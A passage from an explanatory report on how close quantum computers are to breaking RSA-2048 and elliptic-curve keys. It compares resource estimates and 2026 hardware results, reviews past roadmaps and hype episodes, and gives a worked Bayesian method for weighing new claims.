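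*The Pinnacle Architecture* (February 2026), by Webster, Berent and colleagues at Iceberg Quantum, a company in Sydney, estimated that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could factor RSA-2048 in about a month. They kept the 0.1% error rate and the one-microsecond round, and based their algorithm on Gidney's. The saving therefore comes mainly from the error-correcting code, which works only if builders can supply the longer connections it needs between qubits. If a round takes a millisecond, as is typical of neutral atoms, their design needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month.

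In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) doubt that this trade is worthwhile. The Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others instead of four, and these connections do not fit on a flat chip. Its codes also lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders. Babbush and colleagues think a larger machine with simpler parts might be easier to build. Most of them work for Google, which builds chips with the simpler layout, so they have a stake in the question, but the lack of efficient decoders is a real gap.

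Neutral-atom machines can make long connections by moving atoms with laser beams. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes storing 1,480 logical qubits in a block of 5,278 atoms, with additional atoms for error checks. All the researchers work for Oratomic, a company in Pasadena, and several also work for the California Institute of Technology.

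The 10,000 qubits in the title of Cain and colleagues' paper are for an elliptic-curve key. One of their designs for RSA-2048 has 13,255 qubits, but it takes about 0.13 seconds per Toffoli gate, so 6.5 billion gates would take about 27 years. A faster design, which they call preliminary, has about 102,000 qubits and would take 97 days if the machine could perform up to 1,160 Toffoli gates at once. They also had to extrapolate the error rates of their largest codes, because the errors are too rare to simulate directly.

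University researchers were more conservative. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, use a qLDPC code only for memory and surface codes for the calculation. They divide half a million atoms among seven linked modules and assume an error rate of 0.1% and measurements that take a millisecond. If the links deliver 100,000 entangled pairs per second, the run takes about 10% longer than on a single machine. This estimate leaves out long-distance transport and the replacement of lost atoms, which they expect to lengthen each step by about half. In May 2026 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the most basic operations on qLDPC codes, and that decoding these codes took 30 to 100 milliseconds, compared with about one for the surface code. They stress that their study is not a precise prediction, because hardware and methods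 are changing from month to month.

The lowest qubit estimate for a run time of days comes from Pappalardo and colleagues, who estimated in October 2026 that 22,593 qubits could factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. Nine of the ten authors work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds "cat qubits". A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that stores its state in a microwave field. Adding photons to the field makes flips between 0 and 1, called bit flips, exponentially rarer, while errors in the relative phase of 0 and 1, called phase flips, increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits. The design uses about 16 physical qubits for each logical one, compared with about 640 in Gidney's.

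Almost all of this fortyfold reduction comes from the hardware and the codes that suit it. Pappalardo and colleagues use essentially Gidney's algorithm, with slightly more logical qubits (1,433 instead of 1,399). Their assumed phase-flip rate of 0.05% matters little, since doubling it raises the total only to 25,673. Their assumption about bit flips matters far more. A single bit flip anywhere on the chip could spoil a run, so each qubit would have to average about 100 years between them. The longest time experimenters have measured with full control of the qubit is 22 seconds, more than 100 million times shorter. That qubit also had a phase-flip time of only 1.3 microseconds, barely longer than one round of checks.

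Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the bit-flip time stops improving at some point in current experiments, for unknown reasons. As a fallback, they propose a second layer of error correction, which would roughly double the machine to 45,000 qubits and reduce the required bit-flip time to about an hour. That is still about 200 times longer than the best measured time, and nobody has yet designed logical gates for the second layer.

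| Estimate | Physical qubits | Run time | Physical error rate | Time per round | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | Nearest neighbours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | Nearest neighbours |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | Longer links within blocks |
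| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 13,255 | About 27 years | Slightly below 0.1% | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms |
| Same team, faster design | About 102,000 | 97 days | Slightly below 0.1% | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase flips, almost no bit flips | 1 microsecond | Chip with two layers |

A headline such as "from 20 million qubits to 23,000 in seven years" combines two different developments. The fall from 20 million to under a million applies to the kind of machine that Gidney and Ekerå described in 2019, while the further fall to 23,000 depends on qubit connections or error rates that nobody has yet shown on a large machine.

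Even the estimates for ordinary hardware are less certain than their precision suggests. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) replaces the usual assumed error rate of 0.1% with the range measured on superconducting machines. The upper end of the resulting 90% interval for RSA-2048 is about forty times the lower end, and the median is several times the conventional estimate. In *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026), Ivezic adds that Gidney assumed a grid with no defective qubits.

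### Elliptic-curve keys

The 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin and much else would probably be broken before RSA-2048. Breaking one takes about as many logical qubits as factoring RSA-2048 but far fewer gates. Babbush and colleagues estimate that it would take either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On the kind of hardware Gidney assumes, the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and about 20 minutes. They withheld the circuits for security reasons and published a cryptographic proof that they have circuits of the stated size.

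Other estimates use fewer qubits and different hardware. Cain and colleagues estimate about 26,000 atoms and 10 days, and Pappalardo and colleagues estimate no more than 30,000 cat qubits and about an hour. In September 2026, IonQ, which sells trapped-ion computers, announced an estimate of 19,397 ions and 25.7 days per attempt.

### The hardware of 2026

Current machines have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Gate error rates are closer to the target than qubit counts are. Webster and colleagues give 0.1% as typical of neutral atoms and 0.01% as typical of trapped ions, and the estimates for factoring RSA-2048 do not require lower rates. The difficulty is maintaining these rates on a large machine while it runs error correction.

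Google's Willow chip offers the clearest test of the surface code. Google reported that a distance-7 patch had about one logical error in 700 rounds, and that each increase of 2 in the distance divided the error rate by about 2.1. The chip was therefore below the threshold, where a larger patch protects its qubit better. However, Gidney's estimate assumes a factor of around ten. If the factor stayed at 2.1, a logical error rate of 10^-15 would require a distance of about 81 and more than 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, ten times as many as in his design.

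Neutral-atom machines are at a similar stage. Cain and colleagues describe experiments with error rates about half the error-correction threshold and fault-tolerant processing on up to 500 atoms. Experimenters have held 6,100 atoms in one array, but without computing on them. Precise entangling gates have worked only in regions of a few hundred atoms. A round of error checks took several milliseconds, but the estimates assume one millisecond.

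Alice & Bob's *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026) mentions that Quantinuum, which uses trapped ions, ran several logical qubits with fewer errors than the physical ones. This result depended on post-selection, or discarding runs in which the checks found an error. That works for short experiments, but in a run with hundreds of millions of gates, the checks would find errors constantly, so every run would be discarded.

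The gap is widest in the length of the computation. Google kept a distance-5 patch running for up to a million rounds, or about a second, with a decoder that kept pace. The patch stored its qubit but did not calculate with it. One run on RSA-2048 would last 12 hours and use more than a thousand logical qubits. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) translates Gidney's estimate into a target of 1,399 logical qubits and about two errors in ten billion T gates, the smaller gates from which a Toffoli gate can be built.

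### Why small numbers may give little warning

Quantum computers are unlikely to progress evenly from factoring 21 to 35, then 77, and through many more steps to RSA-2048, because error correction has an exponential effect.

A rough calculation for 21 shows that the number of physical qubits needed grows much more slowly than the number of gates. Suppose an error-corrected machine used 40 surface-code patches, including one factory that delivers a magic state every 150 rounds, the same rate as each factory in Gidney's design for RSA-2048. His circuit for factoring 21 has 369 Toffoli gates, so a run would take about 55,000 rounds. At distance 11, the machine would need about 11,500 physical qubits, and about 80% of runs would finish without a logical error. Gidney's machine for RSA-2048 has about 78 times as many physical qubits but performs almost two million times as many Toffoli gates per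 run. The relative increase in qubits is smaller still between large numbers. By his count, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes 742 logical qubits and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes 1,399.

Scott Aaronson wrote that, to someone who understands fault tolerance, asking when quantum computers will factor 35 is like asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce a small nuclear explosion. A chain reaction dies out below the critical mass and grows explosively above it, so no series of gradually larger explosions led up to the bomb. Similarly, error correction doesn't help until the error rate falls below a threshold, and it becomes very effective once the rate is well below that.

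The physicists of 1943 did have an intermediate result, the controlled chain reaction that a reactor in Chicago sustained in December 1942. Google has already demonstrated the counterpart in quantum computing, a logical qubit that becomes more reliable as its patch of physical qubits grows.

Babbush and colleagues apply the same reasoning to elliptic-curve keys, for which other researchers had proposed a series of challenges with increasingly large keys, from 6 bits to 256. They expect progress to come in jumps, as builders overcome one obstacle after another. If a team overcomes all of them before it breaks a 32-bit key, it may need little extra time to break a 256-bit one. They also expect that the most advanced attacks will not be made public. They therefore see a public demonstration on a 32-bit key more as a possible sign that the replacement of old encryption has come too late than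 as a signal to start it.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose a more useful intermediate test, which is to solve a 512-bit version of the discrete logarithm problem. Another widely used kind of encryption depends on this problem being hard. Solving it would take about 6,700 of their cat qubits and 21 minutes, and would use every building block of the attack on RSA-2048, whereas factoring a 128-bit number would not. But by their estimate, a machine that passed the test would already have nearly a third of the qubits needed for RSA-2048.

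Factoring a small number could also raise a false alarm. A machine with an error rate of 0.1% could factor 21 without error correction by repeating the run a few dozen times. This would be an achievement, but it would not bring the builders closer to a machine that corrects errors.

Building a machine 78 times as large is still a huge engineering task, and the machine may fail in ways that smaller ones do not. Google found an example when it ran a simpler code, which corrects only one type of error, for many hours. About once an hour, a burst of errors struck many qubits at once and overwhelmed the code. If bursts kept coming at that rate and each one ruined the computation, only about one 12-hour run in 160,000 would succeed. A one-second test would almost never reveal the problem. The unexplained limit on the bit-flip time of cat qubits may be another obstacle of this kind. Xue and Covey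 report another for neutral atoms, where logical qubits lost information quickly during lattice surgery, a standard way of making surface-code patches interact. They also believe that a machine with several hundred thousand atoms will have to be built from linked modules, and the links could cause problems that no single module has.

These obstacles are good reasons to doubt that a large machine is close, but they do not make the factoring of 21 or 35 a better warning. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress from small keys to large ones may be quick once builders have overcome the obstacles to scaling. Their argument does not cover how long overcoming them will take.

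## Promises about quantum computers and what followed

Outsiders judging when a code-breaking machine might arrive rely partly on the promises of people trying to build one. Some of those promises are more than twenty years old, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

### Goals for 2007 and 2012

In January 2002, a month after IBM announced the first factoring of 15, a panel of physicists and computer scientists met in La Jolla, California, to plan the next ten years of research. They worked for the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a US government agency. The panel included Carlton Caves, who questioned whether NMR machines were true quantum computers, and David Cory, who defended them.

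The plan first appeared in December 2002. The revised edition, ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004), sets these goals:

- By 2007, encode one logical qubit in several physical qubits, correct its errors repeatedly, and move it to another set of physical qubits. The panel expected this to take about ten physical qubits.
- By 2012, nest one error-correcting code inside another and run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits, using about 50 physical qubits.

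The panel called its overall objective for 2012 "a desired outcome, not a prediction", but wrote elsewhere in the same document that it was "realistic to predict" small-scale fault tolerance within a decade. In 2004 the panel considered a faster timetable but decided it was too early to commit to one type of hardware.

The field missed both goals by a wide margin. *Ion-Based Quantum Computing Hardware* (2024) traces the first correction cycles to a three-ion experiment published in 2011, which corrected only phase flips. *Realization of real-time fault-tolerant quantum error correction* (2021) describes a ten-qubit machine that repeatedly corrected both phase flips and bit flips in one logical qubit. Repeated correction came four years late if correcting one type of error is enough, and fourteen years late if both types are required.

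The 2012 goal is harder to judge because it called for nested error-correcting codes, and many builders later chose the surface code, which needs no nesting. In 2025 an experiment ran a compiled circuit for factoring 15 on logical qubits, which arguably met the goal's requirement to run a simple algorithm, up to thirteen years late.

### D-Wave's "commercially viable" computer

On 13 February 2007 D-Wave presented Orion, a 16-qubit machine that it called the world's first commercially viable quantum computer. An audience in California watched it search a database of molecules, plan the seating at a wedding and solve a Sudoku, while the hardware was at the company's headquarters in Canada. According to HPCwire (2007), D-Wave planned to offer 32 qubits online by the end of that year, a 512-qubit machine in mid-2008 and 1,024 qubits by the end of 2008. *Firm claims first "commercial" quantum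 computer* (Johnston, 2007) reported that the company also intended to start selling machines in 2008.

D-Wave made its first sale in May 2011, when Lockheed Martin bought a 128-qubit machine (Merali, 2011, *First Commercial Quantum Computer Is Sold*). A 512-qubit model followed, and D-Wave (2015) announced an upgrade to more than 1,000 qubits. The company had planned to reach 1,024 qubits in 22 months, but it took about eight and a half years to pass 1,000.

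Orion's performance also mattered more than its qubit count. Physics World reported that, by D-Wave's own account, Orion took about 100 times as long to solve a problem as the best classical method on one of the firm's PCs. The chief executive, Herb Martin, conceded in Route Fifty's *Quantum leap* (2007) that the first model was "not really fast". The founder, Geordie Rose, expected additional qubits to close the gap. He planned to scale up quickly and improve the quality of the qubits later, while university groups wanted precise control first.

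Critics asked whether Orion was a quantum computer. In *The Orion Quantum Computer Anti-Hype FAQ* (2007), Aaronson wrote that a demonstration with 16 qubits proves nothing unless outsiders know the error rates and the prospects for scaling. In 2011, D-Wave showed quantum behaviour in a group of eight qubits. Aaronson told Merali that this was only a small step because the company had not demonstrated entanglement. He added that having a famous customer didn't prove the machine worked.

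Some of D-Wave's critics may also have forecast poorly. HPCwire noted that many researchers in 2007 expected commercially viable quantum devices to take another 20 to 50 years. D-Wave sold a machine four years later, but that refutes the forecast only if a sale is enough to make a machine viable. The question matters little for encryption, because D-Wave's annealers can't run Shor's algorithm, and in the 2024 tests their success at factoring random numbers appeared to fall exponentially as the numbers grew.

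### The roadmaps of IBM and Google

In September 2020, IBM made its first set of promises: chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023 (IBM, 2020). The company delivered all three on time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM and UC Berkeley Usher in New Era of Quantum Computing* reported the arrival of the last, called Condor.

IBM's claims about Condor's importance have held up less well. IBM had called Condor an "inflection point" that would mark its ability to implement error correction, and Fortune (2020) suggested it could be the company's first truly useful machine for businesses. Yet IBM's later roadmap still lists the first examples of "quantum advantage", meaning tasks on which quantum computers beat classical ones, as a goal for 2026, using chips with 120 qubits each. In November 2026, IBM (2026) announced plans to go beyond 1,000 qubits in 2027, a number it had already reached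 with Condor.

IBM now also sets targets for the number of gates in a circuit, which are a better measure of progress towards factoring. The target for 2026 is 7,500 gates, about three times as many as in Gidney's circuit for factoring 21. Running his circuit and publishing the full output would be a simple test of what such a machine can do, although bringing distant qubits together would take extra gates and use up some of the margin.

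The next set of promises had mixed results. IBM (2022) planned to connect separate chips and, in 2025, to link three 1,386-qubit processors called Kookaburra into a 4,158-qubit system. IBM (2024) reported working links between chips. But IBM (2025) used the name Kookaburra for a different processor, due in 2026, that would combine a memory for encoded qubits with logic operations. The company had dropped the 4,158-qubit system, which someone checking only for a processor called Kookaburra would miss.

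The change may well have been sensible, since error correction matters more than a large number of noisy qubits. IBM also left both old roadmaps online, with a note that it had since revised its plans. It revised them again in November 2026, reducing the number of processors it planned to link from nine to two, according to *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027* (Holwerda, 2026). The total number of qubits will stay the same because the processors will be larger.

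IBM's most relevant promise for encryption is to deliver Starling, a fault-tolerant machine, in 2029. EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* (2026) gives its planned capacity as about 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs 1,399 logical qubits and about 700 million Toffoli gates per run, so Starling could not carry it out even if IBM delivers it on time. Futurum's *IBM Links Modular Cryogenic Systems* notes that IBM has three intermediate steps left to complete before Starling and has published no data on the accuracy of the links between its modules.

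Google's best-known prediction came from Hartmut Neven, the head of its quantum research group, who said in 2020 that he believed the company could build a million-qubit computer by 2030. Its Willow chip has 105 qubits. Other promises are too vague to check. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computing Roadmaps* (2025) records Microsoft's plan for a fault-tolerant prototype "in years, not decades", which names no year and so could not be judged late for a long time.

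| Made in | By | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | ARDA panel | Repeated correction of a logical qubit | 2007 | 2011 for one type of error, 2021 for both |
| 2002 | ARDA panel | Simple algorithm on several logical qubits | 2012 | By 2025 |
| 2007 | D-Wave | First sale | 2008 | 2011 |
| 2007 | D-Wave | 1,024 qubits | 2008 | More than 1,000 in 2015 |
| 2020 | IBM | 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits | 2021, 2022 and 2023 | All on time |
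| 2022 | IBM | Links between chips | 2024 | Demonstrated in 2024 |
| 2022 | IBM | 4,158 linked qubits | 2025 | Dropped |
| 2020 | Neven, Google | A million qubits | 2030 | Not yet due |
| 2025 | IBM | About 200 logical qubits | 2029 | Not yet due |

### From a paper to a headline

Some of the most alarming news about encryption came from people who said they had already found a way to break it. For example, a 2022 paper by Yan and colleagues estimated that 372 qubits could challenge RSA-2048, and the claim grew stronger as others repeated it.

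The paper appeared in late December. Its abstract said that the study "paves the way to factor large integers of realistic cryptographic significance", and only one sentence, in the conclusion, said that any quantum speedup was unclear. On 3 January 2023 Schneier wrote about the paper on his widely read security blog. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' claims for new quantum code-breaking algorithm raise eyebrows* quotes his first assessment: "It might not be correct, but it's not obviously wrong." His post also included an email from a colleague, Roger Grimes, who had heard that the Chinese team had tested the method "and it worked", though the number factored in the test was only 48 bits long.

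The *Financial Times* published a story the next day. Without Schneier's post, only specialists might have noticed the paper, according to Vumetric's *Chinese researchers' claimed quantum encryption crack looks unlikely* (2023). The newspaper attributed the claim to the researchers, called it startling, and said the method would use current quantum computers, in an opening reproduced in Slashdot's *Chinese Researchers Claim To Find Way To Break Encryption Using Quantum Computers*.

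By then specialists were objecting. Schneier added a correction about Schnorr's algorithm and quoted Aaronson, who called the paper one of the most "actively misleading" he had seen in 25 years. On 7 January Schneier added a link to more commentary and repeated that there was no need to panic.

The Washington Examiner's *Researchers claim method to break encryption using existing quantum computer* (2023) appeared six days later. It said in its first sentence that the machine "already exists" and went on to call the implications serious. About three weeks earlier, Yan and colleagues had only given an estimate for a future experiment. IBM did have a chip with 433 qubits, but Yan and colleagues had also estimated that the circuit would be thousands of steps deep, far more than that chip could run reliably.

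The Hudson Institute, a think tank, made the same comparison with IBM's chip and described 372 qubits as almost within reach. But it also reported the doubts about Schnorr's algorithm and said the critics were right to be sceptical. A journalist or analyst could therefore have found the main objection at the time without doing any mathematics.

The two Chinese results that made news in 2024 had less far to travel, since one of them already had "RSA-2048" in its title.

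### RSA-2048 broken on a mobile phone

In November 2023 Ed Gerck, a researcher who had worked on cryptography for many years, announced on LinkedIn that he had broken RSA-2048. He wrote that the equivalence of quantum computing techniques had been hidden since Pythagoras, in a post that D P copied to a forum for cryptographers (*Scientist claims to have broken RSA 2048, is this for real?*, 2023). In the abstract of his paper, which a participant reproduced in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA*, he said he had done all the computations on a commercial mobile phone or an ordinary Linux desktop. He also announced a product to replace RSA in the abstract, so he stood to gain from the alarm.

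Checking this claim required no expertise in quantum computing. RSA Laboratories had published challenge numbers whose factors nobody else knew. In *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA*, Hallam-Baker (2023) pointed out that anyone able to break RSA could prove it by publishing a factor of one of these numbers, and that Gerck had not. When a journalist asked for a demonstration, Gerck replied, "We cannot risk impersonation." The computer scientist Alan Woodward told the same journalist, in an article reposted by dugmeup, that he would believe the claim when people could send Gerck a number and get back two primes.

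Gerck's reason for refusing was poor, because factoring a challenge number would not have put anyone's messages at risk or revealed the method. Even so, the technology site Tom's Hardware called the claim a "breakthrough" in its headline, though the article said the claims seemed spurious (Slashdot's *Scientist Claims Quantum RSA-2048 Encryption Cracking Breakthrough* carried both).

### Who overstated

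Some of D-Wave's claims about quantum computers were more cautious than others. At the 2007 launch, Rose said he hoped only for a quadratic speedup, which would reduce a million steps to about a thousand. An engineer in the audience reported to Aaronson that Martin, the chief executive, was less careful. D-Wave then stated in a press release that quantum computers can solve "NP-complete" problems, a large family of hard search problems. Most experts believe that no quantum computer can solve all of them efficiently.

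Journalists made this worse. Aaronson complained that nearly every article he read about D-Wave gave readers the false impression that a quantum computer simply tries all the answers at once. insideHPC (2015) still repeated this idea, writing that D-Wave's new machine "evaluates all 2^1000 possible solutions simultaneously".

IBM's press office did not exaggerate when it announced the first factoring of 15. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, *IBM reports quantum computing advance*, the release called the experiment the most complex quantum computation so far. But it also described the problem as a simple version of factoring and quoted a team member who admitted that the answer "may appear to be trivial". Aaronson later cited the experiment as a model because the team had explained exactly how they got the result and what they learned.

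The charge of overpromising is therefore fair for D-Wave's schedule and publicity, the abstract of the 2022 paper and Gerck, but not for most of the people who ran Shor's algorithm on small numbers, since they stated the limits of their results.

In the early 1990s, the computer scientists André Berthiaume and Gilles Brassard joked in a paper that a good way to attract funding for a quantum computer would be to find an efficient quantum algorithm for factoring. According to a note they added to the paper, Shor found one within hours. Cooper quotes the note in *A Re-evaluation of Shor's Algorithm*.

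In March 2022 Sankar Das Sarma, a University of Maryland physicist who works on quantum computing, published one of the best-known criticisms of the field's hype in *MIT Technology Review*. He argued that companies were promising profitable uses without knowing how to achieve them, and compared building useful machines from the noisy qubits of the time to making a smartphone out of vacuum tubes. He still thought that the research was worthwhile and that large machines were possible in the long run.

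Rose had answered a similar complaint in 2007 by saying that someone had to build these machines and critics should be glad somebody was trying. This is a reasonable defence of ambitious projects, but it doesn't justify giving customers and the public dates that the builders have little reason to believe.

### Sceptics who doubt that large machines can work

A few scientists go much further than Das Sarma. In a 2006 paper, Cooper accepts the mathematics of Shor's algorithm but sees practical difficulties in setting many qubits to known starting values and in reading out the answer. Experimenters have since made good progress on both. In the 2021 experiment with ten ions, preparing and reading a physical qubit went wrong about 0.24% of the time on average, compared with 0.17% for the logical qubit. Both rates are low, though the uncertainty is too large to show that the logical qubit was better.

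In *The Case Against Quantum Computing*, published in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued that nobody could ever control all the continuously varying amplitudes of a machine with 1,000 qubits. There are 2^1000 of them, about 10^301, which is far more than the number of particles in the observable universe.

The usual reply is that experimenters don't have to control each of the 2^1000 amplitudes of a 1,000-qubit computer. They control the gates, and the number of gates depends on the algorithm, not on the number of amplitudes. Tossing a thousand coins also has 2^1000 possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and nobody has to control those probabilities one by one. Small inaccuracies in the gates do matter, but the checks in an error-correcting code force a slightly wrong qubit to become either correct or clearly wrong, and the decoder can then repair it.

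The mathematician Gil Kalai has a more specific objection, which experiments can test. He has argued for many years that the effort needed to keep errors rare enough for error correction grows exponentially with the number of qubits. He also expects errors in different qubits to be correlated, which error-correcting codes handle badly. If he is right, larger patches of qubits should protect information no better than smaller ones.

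Google's results with Willow are strong evidence against this, at least up to distance 7, because each increase in patch size roughly halved the logical error rate. Kalai has responded by calling for closer scrutiny of Google's data. His worry about correlated errors still has some basis, since Google found bursts of errors that struck many qubits about once an hour. Those bursts are an engineering problem, and so far nothing suggests that they follow from a law of nature.

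### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptical forecasts can fail too, and people rarely keep a list of them. In the National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019), a committee of US experts wrote that a fully error-corrected machine "appears to be far off" and that they did not expect anyone to break RSA-2048 within the next ten years. That forecast has held so far, but error correction has since progressed quickly. *Trapped-Ion Quantum Computing* (2019) could list only a few error-correction experiments with ions, none of which had produced a logical qubit with fewer errors than the physical ones.

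In 2024, *Demonstration of logical qubits and repeated error correction with better-than-physical error rates* reported that logical qubits on a trapped-ion machine had lower error rates than the physical qubits. The experimenters believed nobody had convincingly achieved this before. Their result relied partly on discarding bad runs, unlike the result from Google's Willow chip later that year.

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2022) combined the number of qubits and the two-qubit error rate into one measure and extrapolated its growth. They estimated a less than 5% chance of a proof of concept for fault-tolerant computing with superconducting qubits before 2026, and the same for a machine able to factor RSA-2048 before 2039. Willow stored a logical qubit without computing on it, so the first forecast still holds if "fault-tolerant computing" is read strictly.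 The second has become more doubtful, because the method extrapolates only hardware progress and the estimated size of the machine needed to factor RSA-2048 has also shrunk.

Many careful people did not foresee that change. In January 2023, articles about the Chinese paper contrasted its 372 qubits with the 20 million or more that experts thought necessary. Das Sarma had written of many millions of qubits, if not billions. It was right to reject the 372-qubit figure, but in May 2025 Gidney cut the 20 million estimate about twentyfold without assuming better hardware.

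Aaronson, who has criticised quantum hype since at least 2007, has become more optimistic. QuEra, a company that builds neutral-atom computers, quotes him as taking seriously the possibility of large fault-tolerant devices by about 2028 or 2029. He added that the previous year's progress had met or exceeded his expectations. QuEra has a commercial reason to publicise this, but Aaronson's record of criticising such companies' claims means his view deserves more weight than a typical endorsement.

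### How far the record can be trusted

The table above lists only a few promises, and they are not a random sample. It includes D-Wave's launch because it was notorious, and the ARDA roadmap because it gave exact goals and dates. Missed dates make better stories than chips that arrive on schedule, so a list compiled from memory will contain too many failures. Companies create the opposite bias when they announce the targets they meet and quietly redefine the others, as IBM did with Kookaburra.

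The entries are not independent either. All the promises that builders kept on time were IBM's, and its three qubit targets came from a single roadmap. Those targets were set no more than about three years ahead and required extending a type of chip that IBM already knew how to make. The ARDA goals required experiments that nobody had yet done. This suggests that a short-term target for a familiar technology deserves more weight than a date for a new capability, but D-Wave missed a short-term target for qubit numbers by more than six years.

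The record therefore gives good reason to doubt a builder's date for something nobody has done before. It does not give a reliable figure for the usual delay, because the delays range from three to fourteen years and depend on how strictly one reads the goal. It also cannot show how well builders predict machines with hundreds of logical qubits, since the first such promise in the table is not due until 2029.

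## How to weigh a claim that a code-breaking machine is near

The record of past promises does not show how late the next one will be, so you have to weigh each new claim mainly on its own evidence. You can do this in five steps:

1. Identify the kind of claim: a factoring run, a resource estimate, a hardware result, a company's target date or a new mathematical attack.
2. Ask which obstacle to a code-breaking machine it removes.
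3. Discount it for the source's record and interests.
4. Update your estimate of how soon such a machine will exist.
5. Decide separately whether to replace your encryption.

### The kind of claim and the obstacle

| Kind of claim | Example | Obstacle it could remove | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring run | 21 on IBM's machines in 2021 | Usually none | Whether the circuit did the multiplications and beat random numbers |
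| Resource estimate | 22,593 cat qubits for RSA-2048 | The size of the machine needed | Whether anyone has built hardware that meets the assumptions |
| Hardware result | Google's Willow chip | Errors that grow with the machine | Whether the logical qubits computed, and whether the team discarded bad runs |
| Company date | IBM's Starling in 2029 | None until the company delivers | Whether the planned machine could run the attack at all |
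| Mathematical attack | The 2022 method based on Schnorr's algorithm | The need for a large quantum computer | Whether it works on random keys of increasing length |

Headlines often make an estimate for a hypothetical machine sound like a report of a real one. Farkas wrote about the cat-qubit estimate under a headline about a quantum computer that could crack internet encryption in three days. No such computer exists, and three days is the runtime of only one of the designs that Pappalardo and colleagues calculated. Another would take 1.25 hours and need about 611,000 qubits. A headline based on that design would have sounded more alarming, even though existing hardware would have been the same.

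An estimate can still be important news if it shows that the task is easier than previously thought without assuming better hardware, as Gidney's 2025 paper does. The cat-qubit estimate mostly replaces the difficulty of building many qubits with the difficulty of achieving long bit-flip times.

Some announcements combine several claims, and it helps to judge them separately. For example, the 2022 paper by Yan and colleagues contained a factoring run, a mathematical method and a resource estimate. The estimate was no longer supported once the method failed on larger numbers.

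A financial interest in a claim is a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Hardware companies need investors, and security companies sell replacements for RSA. Forrester, which advises businesses on technology, says in *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* that a code-breaking machine is also likely by then. It is still right that better algorithms can suddenly bring the date forward, as Gidney's paper showed. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust, such as Google's report of the hourly error bursts that spoiled its own long experiments.

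### A worked update

Suppose that you put the chance of a machine able to break RSA-2048 within five years at 10%. This and all the other numbers in the example are illustrative. A company then announces that it will have such a machine in five years. To update, you need two more estimates: how likely the announcement would be if the machine really were that near (a), and how likely it would be if it were not (b). If p is your original probability, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

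p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

A reader who knows nothing about the industry might set a = 90% and b = 30%, assuming that companies seldom promise what they can't deliver. The new probability is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. A reader who knows the record would expect such announcements whether or not the machine is near, and might raise b to 80%. The result is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or 11%, so the announcement has hardly changed the probability.

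Suppose instead that a laboratory runs a long calculation on dozens of logical qubits, without discarding bad runs, and that a second laboratory repeats the result on its own machine. You might put the probability of seeing this within a year at 60% if a code-breaking machine is five years away, and at 10% if it is not. If you started with a 10% probability that the machine is five years away, the result would raise it to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%.

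Past hype affects this figure much less, because exaggerated press releases don't make two laboratories much more likely to get the same wrong result. A cautious reader might raise b only from 10% to 11%.

| News | a | b, ignoring past hype | New probability | b, allowing for past hype | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company press release | 90% | 30% | 25% | 80% | 11% |
| Replicated logical-qubit result | 60% | 10% | 40% | 11% | 38% |

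The strength of the evidence depends on a divided by b. If this ratio is exactly 1, the news is no evidence either way. Allowing for hype lowers the ratio from 3 to about 1.1 for the press release, but only from 6 to about 5.5 for the replicated result.

Readers who start with different probability estimates will still disagree after seeing the same replicated result. Someone who began at 1% ends up at about 5%, and someone who began at 30% ends up at about 70%.

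Readers can easily make the mistake of counting the same news several times. Treating five articles about one press release as independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise an estimate from 10% to 96%. Another easy mistake is to update only when something happens. A replicated result within a year might have a probability of 60% if a code-breaking machine is near and 11% if it is not. If the year passes without one, an estimate of 10% should fall to about 5%. This works only if builders would publish such a result, and a government laboratory might not.

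### Forecasts as they stood in late 2026

The longest-running survey of experts comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that has worked on it with the security company evolutionQ since 2019. The seventh edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (9 March 2026), reports that the 26 participating experts put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer at 28% to 49% within 10 years and 51% to 70% within 15.

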